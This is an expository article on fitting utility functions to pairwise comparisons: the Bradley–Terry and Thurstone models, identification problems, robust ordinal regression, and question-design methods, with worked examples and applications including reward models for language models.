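# Preference learning from pairwise comparisons and under-identified utility functions

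## What does it mean to fit a utility function to comparisons?

Preference learning from pairwise comparisons is a set of methods for working out what people value. A researcher asks a respondent which of two options they prefer, then repeats the question with many other pairs. Each question is a pairwise comparison. The researcher then tries to assign each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. This assignment is a utility function. Economists fit utility functions to purchases and survey answers, psychologists to judgments of sounds and faces, and AI developers to people's verdicts on the text that language models write.

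Comparisons are appealing largely because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. But the same picks can fit more than one utility function. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those preferences exactly as well as 100, 2 and 1. The two sets differ when their numbers are averaged to judge a gamble. An even chance of tea or water is worth the same as a certain coffee under the first set, but about 25 times as much under the second. Both belong to the compatible set, which is all the utility functions that fit the data under the stated assumptions.

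### Preference relations

A preference relation specifies which options in a set a person ranks at least as high as which others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this relation to define strict preference and indifference. A person strictly prefers B to A if they rank B at least as high as A but don't rank A at least as high as B. They are indifferent if they rank each at least as high as the other.

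Completeness requires that a person can rank any two options, if only as equals. That is plausible for investment portfolios but much less so when one option is teaching two more people to read and the other is having two more people reach the age of sixty. For economists who define preference as choice, completeness follows from the definition, since a person facing two options has to end up with one of them. Similarly, in a forced choice, where respondents must pick an option and may not answer "equal" or "neither", the data look complete whether or not the respondents had a view.

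Transitivity requires that anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A person who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity, and no utility function can fit that person's answers, because the number for A would have to be larger than itself. The usual argument that such a cycle is irrational is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates with a stamp collector who will pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. After three swaps, the collector holds the original stamp and is 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that some sum is always worth paying for the next swap, which critics dispute. People can also fall into cycles for understandable reasons. Suppose three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a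 nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 a nicer blue ball than box 1, and the remaining balls in each pair of boxes are equally attractive. Someone who goes by the visible difference each time will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

A utility function u represents a person's preferences if, for every pair of options A and B, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the person ranks A at least as high as B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. These two properties allow the options to be ranked in order, possibly with ties. Assigning larger numbers to higher-ranked options, and the same number to tied options, gives the function.

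### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

How much the numbers mean depends on the scale. On an **ordinal** scale, such as finishing positions in a race, only the order counts, so any other numbers in the same order would do equally well. The *Decision Theory* entry shows what goes wrong with arithmetic on such numbers. In its example, one gamble gives even odds of options numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the 5 as 10 keeps all four options in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better.

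On an **interval** scale, differences are also meaningful, but the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the gap between 41 and 43 degrees is the same as the gap between 27 and 29. Gambles let us measure utility on this kind of scale, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To place Bangkok between the other two, we offer a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4, and both scales represent the same preferences.

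This works only if the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person acts as if maximising expected utility exactly when their preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that, for any three options in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The fourth, independence, requires that mixing the same third option, with the same chance, into two lotteries never reverses the preference between them. The utility function u is then unique up to a positive linear transformation, meaning that any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

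A **ratio** scale also has a natural zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning. Length is an example, since 12 metres is twice 6 metres in any unit. The zero matters for graded comparisons, which are pairwise comparisons that include how much better one option is, for example "ten times as valuable". In the holiday example, Cardiff is worth a third more than Bangkok on the scale from 0 to 1 but a quarter more on the scale from 1 to 5, although both scales describe the same traveller. "Ten times as valuable" therefore has no definite meaning without an agreed zero, such as the value of nothing happening.

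Without further assumptions, none of these scales lets us compare utility between people. Two travellers may have the same preferences over every lottery and both rank Cardiff first, even though one would be delighted to go there and the other considers it only the least bad option.

### Scores from noisy answers

So far the respondent has been perfectly consistent. Real respondents give different answers to the same question on different days, so statisticians usually fit a model of how often one option wins. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model:

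P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If A has a score of 3 and B a score of 2, the difference is 1, and the formula derived later gives A a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The respondent should therefore pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Adding 10 to both scores keeps the difference at 1, so scores of 13 and 12 also give 73 per cent. Doubling the scores to 6 and 4 raises the difference to 2 and the prediction to about 88 per cent, so a researcher with enough answers can tell these scores apart from 3 and 2.

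Choice frequencies give information about the distance between options without lotteries, but that information depends on the assumed curve connecting score differences with choice frequencies. The Thurstone model uses a normal distribution where the Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic one, so the same frequencies produce somewhat different distances. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the two fits are usually very similar in practice. Neither distance necessarily measures strength of preference, since an option with a small but obvious advantage can win nearly every comparison.

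### Identification

In econometrics, a quantity is identified when the model, together with unlimited data of the given kind, fixes it uniquely. Lewbel (2018) proposed a similar definition in *The Identification Zoo* after finding more than two dozen terms in use for different kinds of identification. If two different values would produce the same data, no estimator can distinguish them, however large the sample, so the question of identification comes before estimation.

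Some failures of identification are harmless. Adding 10 to every Bradley–Terry score changes no prediction, so a researcher can fix one score at zero. Lewbel considers such a convention harmless if it leaves the quantities of interest unaffected, which depends on how the scores are used. For example, if a survey asks people whether they would pay more than a stated sum for a service, the score is an amount in dollars, and a researcher who rescales it for convenience gets the willingness to pay wrong. Below, a utility function is "identified" if the data and assumptions determine it up to harmless changes of unit and zero point, and under-identified if they are compatible with several answers that differ in ways that matter.

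Information can be lost in going from a person's answers to their preference relation, and again in going from that relation to a utility function. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018), in *Preference Identification*, observe that decision theorists usually reserve the word "identified" for the second step and assume the whole preference relation is known. An experimenter doesn't have the whole relation, so Chambers and colleagues studied what can be learned from a growing list of pairwise choices. They gave conditions under which any sequence of preference relations that fit the choices converges to the true one as the list grows. The experimenter can also pick a sequence of utility functions that converges to the true one, but an arbitrary sequence of utility functions that fit the choices may not.

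### Three troubles that look alike

A fitted utility function can mislead for three different reasons, and the fitting program's output often looks the same in each case.

**Too little data.** A plain Bradley–Terry fit gives an infinite score to a chess player who has won every game. More games, including some losses, would normally make the score finite. Chambers and colleagues give a subtler case. A subject always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, but the experimenter asks only about fractions strictly between 0 and 1. Answers for all such pairs would imply that 1 is at least as good as 0, assuming that preferences are continuous (have no sudden jumps). But after any finite number of answers, some continuous preference relation still fits them all and ranks 0 strictly above 1.

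A million consistent choices between guaranteed trips to Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can show that Bangkok ranks second, but not where its utility lies between the other two. More choices of the same kind would not help, so the researcher has to ask a different kind of question, such as one about lotteries.

Many people's choices between certain gambles, first described by the French economist Maurice Allais in 1953, fit no expected-utility function. The version in *Decision Theory* uses 100 tickets. People who show this pattern prefer $2,400 for sure to a gamble with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. They also prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. After cancelling the terms common to both sides, the first preference requires 0.34·u(2400) to be greater than 0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0), and the second requires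 it to be smaller. More data cannot remove this contradiction. An ordinal utility function can still rank the four gambles, but we have to drop the expected-utility assumption and, with it, the lottery method of measuring distances between utilities.

The three are easy to confuse partly because an assumption can hide a gap in the data. The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model identifies score differences that the order of the options alone would leave open, without anyone answering another question. This helps if the curve is right, but if it is wrong, the researcher ends up with a precise but mistaken utility function instead of an under-identified one.

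### Where the methods come from and who uses them

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out a statistical method for inferring the distance between two items from the proportion of judgments that favoured one of them. He also applied the law to social values, such as the relative seriousness of offences, in work later collected in *The Measurement of Value*. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 (some histories give 1928) as a way of rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Economists developed a separate approach. Vilfredo Pareto had argued early in the century that nobody could measure quantities of pleasure and that economists should work only with the order of preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further, proposing to define preference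 by choice alone, an approach economists call revealed preference. Machine-learning researchers were training agents on human ratings and rankings by 2011, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the method to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices, and trained simulated robots and Atari players to maximise the fitted score. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In the standard model, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap between two options grows, but human raters continue to make some mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues modified the model to assume a 10 per cent chance of a random answer.

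The same few formulas are now used in fields that have little else in common. Hamilton and colleagues list journal citations, college sports, animal behaviour, wine tasting, university rankings, the choice of fonts and the marking of schoolwork. Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) adds facial attractiveness and genetics. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) names sport, psychometrics and social science, and the alignment of AI systems as notable applications. Liu and colleagues describe two uses in AI. Developers fit reward models, which are utility functions over a system's outputs, and use them to train the system. Evaluators rank finished language models by fitting people's votes between pairs of answers. Such a ranking needs only the order to be right, but training a system to maximise a score depends on much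 more than the order of the scores.

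## How many utility functions fit answers that are perfectly consistent?

Even if a respondent never makes a mistake or contradicts an earlier answer, infinitely many utility functions will fit. For the person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, utilities of 3, 2.9 and 1 fit as well as the earlier 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. With 3, 2.9 and 1, a certain coffee has a utility of 2.9 and an even chance of tea or water has only 2. With 3, 2 and 1, the two are equal, and with 100, 2 and 1, the gamble has the higher utility.

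The three scales still differ when we give them the same unit and zero point. If we put water at 0 and tea at 1 on each, coffee is at 0.5, about 0.01 and 0.95. Any other number strictly between 0 and 1 would fit the answers just as well.

This respondent compared every pair, but many surveys leave most pairs out, and then even the order is uncertain. Suppose there are four options and we know only that the respondent prefers A to B and C to D. Of the 24 possible rankings without ties, six fit: ABCD, ACBD, ACDB, CABD, CADB and CDAB. Either A or C could be the best. A ranks above D in five of the six, but we can't conclude that the probability is five in six, because we have no reason to think the six rankings are equally likely. If a survey covers ten options in five separate pairs, 113,400 rankings fit the answers.

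How much another answer would help depends on which pair is compared. Comparing A and C leaves three of the six rankings, whichever wins. Comparing B and C leaves only ABCD if B wins, but five rankings if C wins.

### A two-attribute example

Researchers often learn more from each answer by assuming that utility depends on a few attributes of the options. For example, flats might be rated for size and location, with higher ratings being better, so that (3, 1) means a flat rated 3 for size and 1 for location. If a flat's utility is w times its size rating plus (1 − w) times its location rating, where w lies between 0 and 1, then the only unknown is the weight w.

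A respondent chooses (3, 1) over (1, 2). The utility of (3, 1) is 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w, and the utility of (1, 2) is w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − w. The choice therefore requires 1 + 2w > 2 − w, so w > 1/3. The respondent also chooses (1, 3) over (2, 1), which requires 3 − 2w > 1 + w, so w < 2/3. The compatible set contains every weight between 1/3 and 2/3.

The answers don't determine whether the flat rated (2, 2) or the one rated (3, 1) has the higher utility. The first has a utility of 2 for any weight w, and the second has a higher utility only if w is above 1/2. The table gives the utilities of all five flats for two weights in the compatible set.

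| Flat | Utility | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 + 2w | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| (1, 3) | 3 − 2w | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| (2, 1) | 1 + w | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| (1, 2) | 2 − w | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Both weights reproduce the respondent's two answers, yet 0.4 makes (1, 3) the best flat and 0.6 makes (3, 1) the best.

The weighted sum also determines the answer for some pairs that nobody asked about. A flat rated (5, 1) is worth 1 + 4w, and a flat rated (2, 2) is worth 2, so the first is worth more for any w above 1/4. A respondent whose weight is above 1/3 must therefore prefer (5, 1), although (2, 2) has the better location.

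### Necessary and possible preferences

UTA, an older method for ranking options with several attributes, fits one compatible utility function and ranks every option by it. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, objected that the choice of function is arbitrary unless the person whose preferences are being modeled makes it, and that most people can't judge between the shapes of fitted curves. They proposed keeping all the compatible functions, an approach now known as robust ordinal regression. Option a is necessarily preferred to option b if a is at least as good as b under every compatible function, and possibly preferred if a is at least as good as b under at least one.

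To find out which holds, a program calculates the smallest and largest values of U(a) − U(b) over the compatible set. The preference for a over b is necessary if the smallest value is zero or more, and possible if the largest value is zero or more. In the two-attribute example, U(5, 1) − U(2, 2) is 4w − 1, which runs from 1/3 to 5/3, so the preference for (5, 1) is necessary. The difference U(3, 1) − U(2, 2) is 2w − 1, which runs from −1/3 to 1/3, so a preference for either flat is possible.

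Before the respondent answers anything, the only necessary preferences are for options that are at least as good as the alternative on every attribute. Each answer that doesn't merely confirm one of these preferences adds at least one pair to the necessary preferences and removes at least one from the possible ones. Greco and colleagues therefore suggest working in rounds, showing the respondent the necessary ranking and letting them add to it or object.

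Possible preferences, unlike necessary ones, need not be transitive. With a low enough weight on size, (1.9, 1.9) beats (3, 1), and with a high enough weight, (3, 1) beats (2, 2). But no weight makes (1.9, 1.9) beat (2, 2), which is rated higher on both attributes. Combining preferences that are each merely possible is therefore a mistaken way to build a ranking.

Whether a preference is "necessary" also depends on which functions we consider. Greco and colleagues use a model more general than a weighted sum. It adds up a separate value for each attribute and requires only that a higher rating never lowers that value. Suppose that size is worth 0 at a rating of 1 and 1 at any rating from 2 upwards, and that location ratings of 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 0.5 and 1.5. Both of the respondent's answers still fit, but (2, 2) is now worth 1.5 and (5, 1) only 1, because raising size above 2 adds nothing.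 The preference for (5, 1) was necessary only as long as we assumed that each extra point of size is worth as much as the last. If no function in the chosen family fits all the answers, Greco and colleagues either allow a limited amount of error or look for the smallest set of answers to remove so that the rest fit.

The approach is still in use, and *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) applies the same two definitions. A few functions can sometimes represent the whole set. In a worked example with ten countries, *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) finds three functions that all satisfy every necessary preference. Each pair left open is ranked one way by at least one of the three and the opposite way by another. For the five flats in the table, the weights 0.4 and 0.6 are enough.

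Other researchers choose a single answer from the middle of the set. *PREF-XAI* (2026) describes a method for choosing explanations of a machine-learning model to suit a user, based on how the user ranks a few sample explanations. Many sets of weights fit such a ranking, so the method draws 10,000 of them uniformly at random and can average them. An alternative is to pick the weights that satisfy the ranking by the widest margin. In the two-attribute example, both procedures give w = 1/2, so (2, 2) and (3, 1) score the same. This tie comes from the procedure, but the respondent may clearly prefer one of the two flats.

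Counting how many of the sampled weights favour each flat has a similar weakness, because the result depends on how we draw the weights. If we draw w uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3, (3, 1) beats (2, 2) in half of the draws. If we instead draw the ratio of the two weights uniformly between 1/2 and 2, it wins in two thirds. The respondent's answers give no reason to prefer one way of drawing to the other.

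### Predicting answers without knowing the weights

A researcher may want to know w, or only to predict what the respondent will choose next. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, showed that it can be possible to achieve one of these goals without the other. They studied weighted sums of m attributes, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In their "passive" setting, the pairs come at random from a source that the researcher doesn't control.

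If the answers contain no errors, predicting further answers is fairly easy. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of attributes, and roughly doubles each time the researcher wants to halve the share of wrong predictions. This is because if two sets of weights often disagree about the pairs that come up, an answer soon rules one of them out, and if they rarely disagree, they make almost the same predictions.

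Recovering the weights can be impossible, even from unlimited data. Ge and colleagues prove this with a source that produces only pairs in which one option is better on every attribute, such as (3, 2) and (1, 1). The respondent always picks the better option, whatever the weights. A researcher could therefore set w to 0.1 or 0.9 and get perfect held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in fitting that the model predicts correctly. That accuracy is guaranteed only for new pairs from the same source. When the respondent has to trade size against location, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 can give opposite predictions. A source with a varied enough mixture of trade-offs will narrow the weights down.

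Researchers who can choose the questions can make each answer halve the range of possible weights. In the two-attribute example, they could offer a flat rated (1, 0) against one rated (t, t), for any t between 0 and 1. The first is worth w and the second is worth t, so the answer shows whether w is above or below t. Starting from the interval between 1/3 and 2/3, they would set t to 1/2, then to the middle of whichever half remained, and so on. Ten answers would narrow w to an interval about 0.0003 wide.

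The algorithm that Ge and colleagues propose for m attributes runs this kind of search along each of m − 1 directions, because the last weight follows from the others. It needs a number of questions proportional to m·log(√m/ε) to bring the estimated weights within a distance ε of the true ones. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes only a few more questions per attribute. The estimated weights also predict answers well, since weights that are nearly right give the wrong answer only for options that are nearly tied.

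However, the researcher must be able to construct an option with almost any combination of attributes. People may be unable to picture a flat rated 0.53 for both size and location, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge the common complaint that artificial questions are hard to interpret. They reply that other researchers have generated informative artificial examples for tasks such as classifying text. They also note that developers who train language models on human preferences already choose carefully which pairs to ask people about.

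Errors can make the weights easier to recover. An error-free respondent always prefers (2, 1) to (1, 1), which gives no information about w. The two flats differ in utility by w, so under a Bradley–Terry model, a respondent who picks (2, 1) 60 per cent of the time has a w of about 0.41. As with any Bradley–Terry score, the extra information comes from the assumed curve, which here includes an assumption about how noisy the answers are. Ge and colleagues, for cases where errors only get in the way, have the researcher repeat each chosen question and use the majority answer.

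Since the early 2000s, marketing researchers have used chosen questions to find out how customers weigh a product's features. In their "polyhedral method", the weights compatible with a customer's answers form a many-sided solid, and each question aims to cut it roughly in half. Halving the volume doesn't guarantee that the solid shrinks to a point, because nearly parallel cuts leave a long, thin sliver, and the weights at its two ends can still be very different. According to Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, it was an open question whether the standard method always ends in a single point. They avoid slivers by first fixing a set of cuts at right angles to one another, then working out which questions would make them. They prove that each round reduces the greatest distance between compatible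 weights by at least a constant factor if the answers contain no errors. In their experiments with weighted sums, the new method narrowed the weights about as well as the old one, so its main advantage there is the guarantee.

### When the questions never run out

So far the researcher has known the form of the utility function. Chambers and colleagues drop that assumption and ask whether enough comparisons would still reveal the subject's preference relation. They illustrate how comparisons can fail to do so with a subject who always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1.

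Suppose the experimenter has asked about every pair drawn from 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) describes V-shaped utility functions that fit such answers. One of them falls in a straight line from a utility of 1 at 0 to a utility of 0 at 0.1, then rises back to a utility of 1 at 1. It fits all 36 answers, yet it ranks 0 and 1 equally. Asking the subject to choose between 0.05 and 0.1 would rule it out, but a similar function with its low point at 0.05 would fit all 37 answers.

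Only the full, infinite list of answers about fractions would rule out every such function. Chambers and colleagues prove more generally that if two continuous preference relations agree on every pair of options from a densely spread set, they agree on all pairs.

The errors can extend across the whole scale. Whatever the subject's true preference, an experimenter can keep choosing continuous preferences that fit every answer so far but approach total indifference as the answers accumulate. For example, the fitted utility function could swing up and down between the options already asked about, with the swings getting faster as more answers come in. Close to any option there would then be some options that rank very high and others that rank very low, so in the limit no option ranks above another.

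Monotonicity, the requirement that more of a good thing is better, prevents this. Suppose the options are baskets of bread and cheese, and the subject chooses 5 kilos of bread and 2 of cheese over 3 of bread and 4 of cheese. Anyone who wants more of both must also prefer 5.1 and 2.1 kilos to 2.9 and 3.9. Each answer therefore applies to a whole range of nearby pairs, and a function can no longer vary freely between the baskets in the experiment. Chambers and colleagues prove that, if the true preference and the fitted ones are all continuous and strictly monotone, the fitted preferences converge to the true one, whichever fitting preference the experimenter picks at each stage.

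A person forced to choose between two baskets has to pick one even if they find both equally good, so their choice shows only that they consider the chosen basket at least as good as the other. Under this reading, a utility function that gives every basket the same value fits any set of answers. Assuming monotonicity, meaning that people prefer more to less, rules out that function before any answers are collected.

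Chambers and colleagues also give more general conditions. The options must be spread densely through the whole range, and the experimenter must eventually ask about every pair of them. Every preference under consideration must be "locally strict", meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options as close as we like to x and y for which the preference is strict. This rules out regions in which the subject is indifferent between all options. Finally, if a sequence of these preferences approaches a limit, that limit must also be under consideration. The V-shaped functions show why this last condition matters, because each is locally strict but the relation they approach is not. Similar conditions suffice when the subject sometimes errs, as long as the subject is more likely to follow their preference than to go against it. In that case, the experimenter draws the pairs at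 random and picks the preference that contradicts the fewest choices.

Monotonicity is an assumption about the subject, and the experimenter needs a reason for it. It is plausible for money and baskets of goods. Chambers and colleagues point out that for places at different schools, it would mean that every family ranks the schools in the same order. The theorems also describe what happens as the number of questions grows without limit, so they guarantee nothing about a particular survey of 200 comparisons. They do provide a kind of warning if the assumption is badly wrong, because either the answers eventually fit no continuous, strictly monotone preference, or the set of such preferences that fit shrinks towards a single one.

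### From preferences to utility functions

Even an experimenter who knows someone's preferences exactly can go wrong in choosing a utility function to represent them. Suppose utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for three prizes represent someone's preferences over all lotteries. Then so do 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, and so do 1.003, 1.002 and 1.001. An experimenter who moved further along this sequence after each new answer would have a correct function every time, but the utilities would approach 1, 1 and 1, which represent someone who doesn't care which prize they get. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, use an example of this kind to argue that a utility function can be unique, up to its unit and zero point, without being recoverable from finite data. Fixing the overall size of the numbers doesn't help, because the gaps between them can still shrink to zero.

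Fixing both ends of the scale helps. Chambers and colleagues consider options that pay sums of money, and set the utility of the smallest sum to 0 and that of the largest to 1. They prove that, for many standard models of choice under uncertainty, the utility functions then converge whenever the preferences do. Scoring each lottery by the certain sum that the person considers equally good also works. The economist Andreu Mas-Colell had earlier proved that a suitable convention exists under very general conditions, but his theorem gives no simple way to find it. The resulting function may also lack the quantities that economists want to estimate, such as a person's attitude to risk.

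Setting water at 0 and tea at 1 also fixes both ends of the drinker's scale, but coffee can still go anywhere in between, because a preference relation over three drinks without lotteries contains only their order. In the theorem about money, the options include lotteries, so the preference relation determines how far each sum's utility lies between those of the smallest and largest sums.

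## How are noisy answers turned into numerical scores?

When a respondent's answers vary from day to day, a researcher can estimate the gap in value between two options from how often each is chosen. This assumes that people waver more between options that are close in value, so a 60–40 split indicates a small gap and a 95–5 split a large one. The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models express this as a formula in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random error that changes with each choice.

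### Utility plus random error

Options A and B have fixed utilities u(A) and u(B), and errors e(A) and e(B) that stand for anything that varies between occasions, such as mood or attention. The respondent picks A if u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B), or equivalently if e(B) − e(A) < u(A) − u(B). The probability of choosing A therefore depends on the utility gap u(A) − u(B) and on the distribution of e(B) − e(A).

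Thurstone assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution. If they are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, their difference is also normal, with a standard deviation of σ√2. This gives

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To get from a frequency to a utility gap, the researcher works backwards. Φ(0.84) is about 0.80, so an option that wins 80 per cent of the time is 0.84 units ahead, with σ√2 as the unit.

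The Bradley–Terry model follows from the same assumptions with a different error, the Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel error falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Write a for exp(u(A)) and b for exp(u(B)), and suppose that A's utility plus error comes to x on some occasion. B's total is then lower with probability exp(−b·e^(−x)). We have to average this over all the values that x could take, which have the density a·e^(−x)·exp(−a·e^(−x)). Substituting t for e^(−x) turns the average into a simple integral over t from zero to infinity:

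P(A over B) = ∫ a·exp(−(a + b)t) dt = a / (a + b)

The logistic formula gives the probability that A is chosen over B as 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))), where u is an option's utility. In this model, the utility gap u(A) − u(B) is the natural logarithm of the odds that A is chosen. If A is chosen 80 per cent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so its utility is ln 4, or about 1.39, units higher than B's.

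Hamilton and colleagues describe a rationale for Gumbel errors that Thompson and Singh proposed in 1967. Suppose a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the sensation is approximately normally distributed, which gives the Thurstone model. If the mind registers only the strongest, the sensation follows one of three extreme value distributions, most often the Gumbel, and all three lead to the Bradley–Terry model. Few researchers who fit either model have evidence about which process produced their data.

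### Fitting the scores

With three or more options, the observed frequencies rarely match any set of scores exactly. Researchers therefore usually look for the scores that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Whether there is a single best set depends on which pairs the respondents compared. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best scores make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. We can calculate them using only each option's total wins and the number of times each pair was compared.

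*Models for Paired Comparison Data* analyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna said where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Counting each undecided student as half a vote for each city gives London 66 per cent. With Stockholm set at zero, the Thurstone scores are 0.24 for Milan, 0.33 for both St. Gallen and Barcelona, 0.56 for Paris and 0.98 for London. The gap of 0.42 between London and Paris gives London a predicted share of 66 per cent, which matches the votes. Some of the variation here is between students rather than within each student's answers, but the formula is the same.

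Splitting the undecided students evenly between the two universities is crude. An alternative in the same review assumes that students report no preference whenever the momentary difference between two universities is smaller than some threshold. The estimated threshold is 0.15, which implies that about 12 per cent of students would report no preference between two equally good universities. Using this method hardly changes the scores in this survey, but the change can be larger when more respondents are undecided.

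The method also works when utility is a weighted sum of attributes, as with the flats rated for size and location. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the Bradley–Terry model then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two options' attributes. Logistic regression is a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes. To build a reward model, developers often take a trained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to maximize the probability it gives to people's choices.

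### A small gap or a quiet mind?

The probability in the Thurstone formula depends only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise. *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (2020) uses a general version, in which the gap is divided by the standard deviation of the error difference and Φ of the result is the probability. A gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives Φ(1), or 84 per cent, and so does a gap of 10 with a standard deviation of 10. The answers of a respondent who cares very little which option they get but chooses carefully could therefore look the same as those of one who cares ten times as much but is easily distracted.

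In *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters*, Glickman (1993) notes that researchers cannot estimate both the scores and the amount of noise from wins and losses alone. They therefore set the noise to a conventional value. Glickman's model of American football instead uses the margin of victory in points, which shows how much a team's results vary around its average. Response times might also help researchers estimate the noise.

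This convention is harmless for ranking options if the noise is the same for every pair. If it isn't, the fitted gaps mix up differences in utility with differences in noise. Suppose a tired respondent has the same utilities as a fresh one but four times the noise. When two options differ in utility by 2, the fresh respondent chooses the better one 98 per cent of the time and the tired respondent only 69 per cent. If we fit each respondent separately with a noise of 1, the gaps come out as 2 and 0.5, and the tired respondent appears to have much weaker preferences.

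Noise can also vary between pairs for the same respondent. Similar options tend to share the same errors, which cancel when the respondent compares them. For example, the weather at home may change how much someone wants a week in Rome, but it changes how much they want the same week with a free breakfast by the same amount. If each option's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the version with breakfast is 0.4 units better, a respondent with independent errors would pick it about 61 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.98 between the errors, the standard deviation of their difference falls from 1.41 to 0.2, and the respondent picks it about 98 per cent of the time. A model that assumes independent errors would then estimate the gap between the two options as 2.8, seven times its true size.

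### How much the shape of the noise matters

If A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 94.1 per cent of the time. Odds multiply along a chain in this model, so two steps at 4 to 1 give 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17. The Thurstone model adds score gaps instead. An 80 per cent win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.8416, so the gap between A and C is 1.683, and the predicted win rate is Φ(1.683), or 95.4 per cent, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

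These predictions differ by only about 1.27 percentage points, so telling them apart takes a lot of data. The standard error of a share this close to 95 per cent is about 0.22/√n after n comparisons. We have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, if it is about 2.8 standard errors. This requires (2.8 × 0.22 / 0.0127)², or roughly 2,400, comparisons of A with C, assuming we know the two 80 per cent figures exactly. If we have to estimate them as well, we need around 4,000 comparisons of each of the three pairs.

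The Vienna survey is far too small for such a test. From the London–Paris and Paris–Stockholm results, the Bradley–Terry rule predicts that 83.1 per cent will prefer London to Stockholm, and the Thurstone rule predicts 83.8 per cent. The actual figure was 85.6 per cent, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

The statistician Hal Stern asked the general question in the title of *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992). In a linear model, the probability of a win depends only on the difference between two scores. According to Glickman, Stern's answer was that the popular models tend to fit data equally well or equally poorly, so the choice between them is somewhat arbitrary. Stern had already shown, in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990), that the two standard models are the ends of a single family. In this family, two players score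 points at random, each at their own rate, and the first to reach r points wins. If r is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and as r grows it approaches the Thurstone model. In our example, setting r to 2 gives A a 94.7 per cent chance of beating C, which is between the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone predictions.

But the models differ much more on options that are far apart. The table extends the chain, with each option beating the next 80 per cent of the time.

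| Steps apart | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
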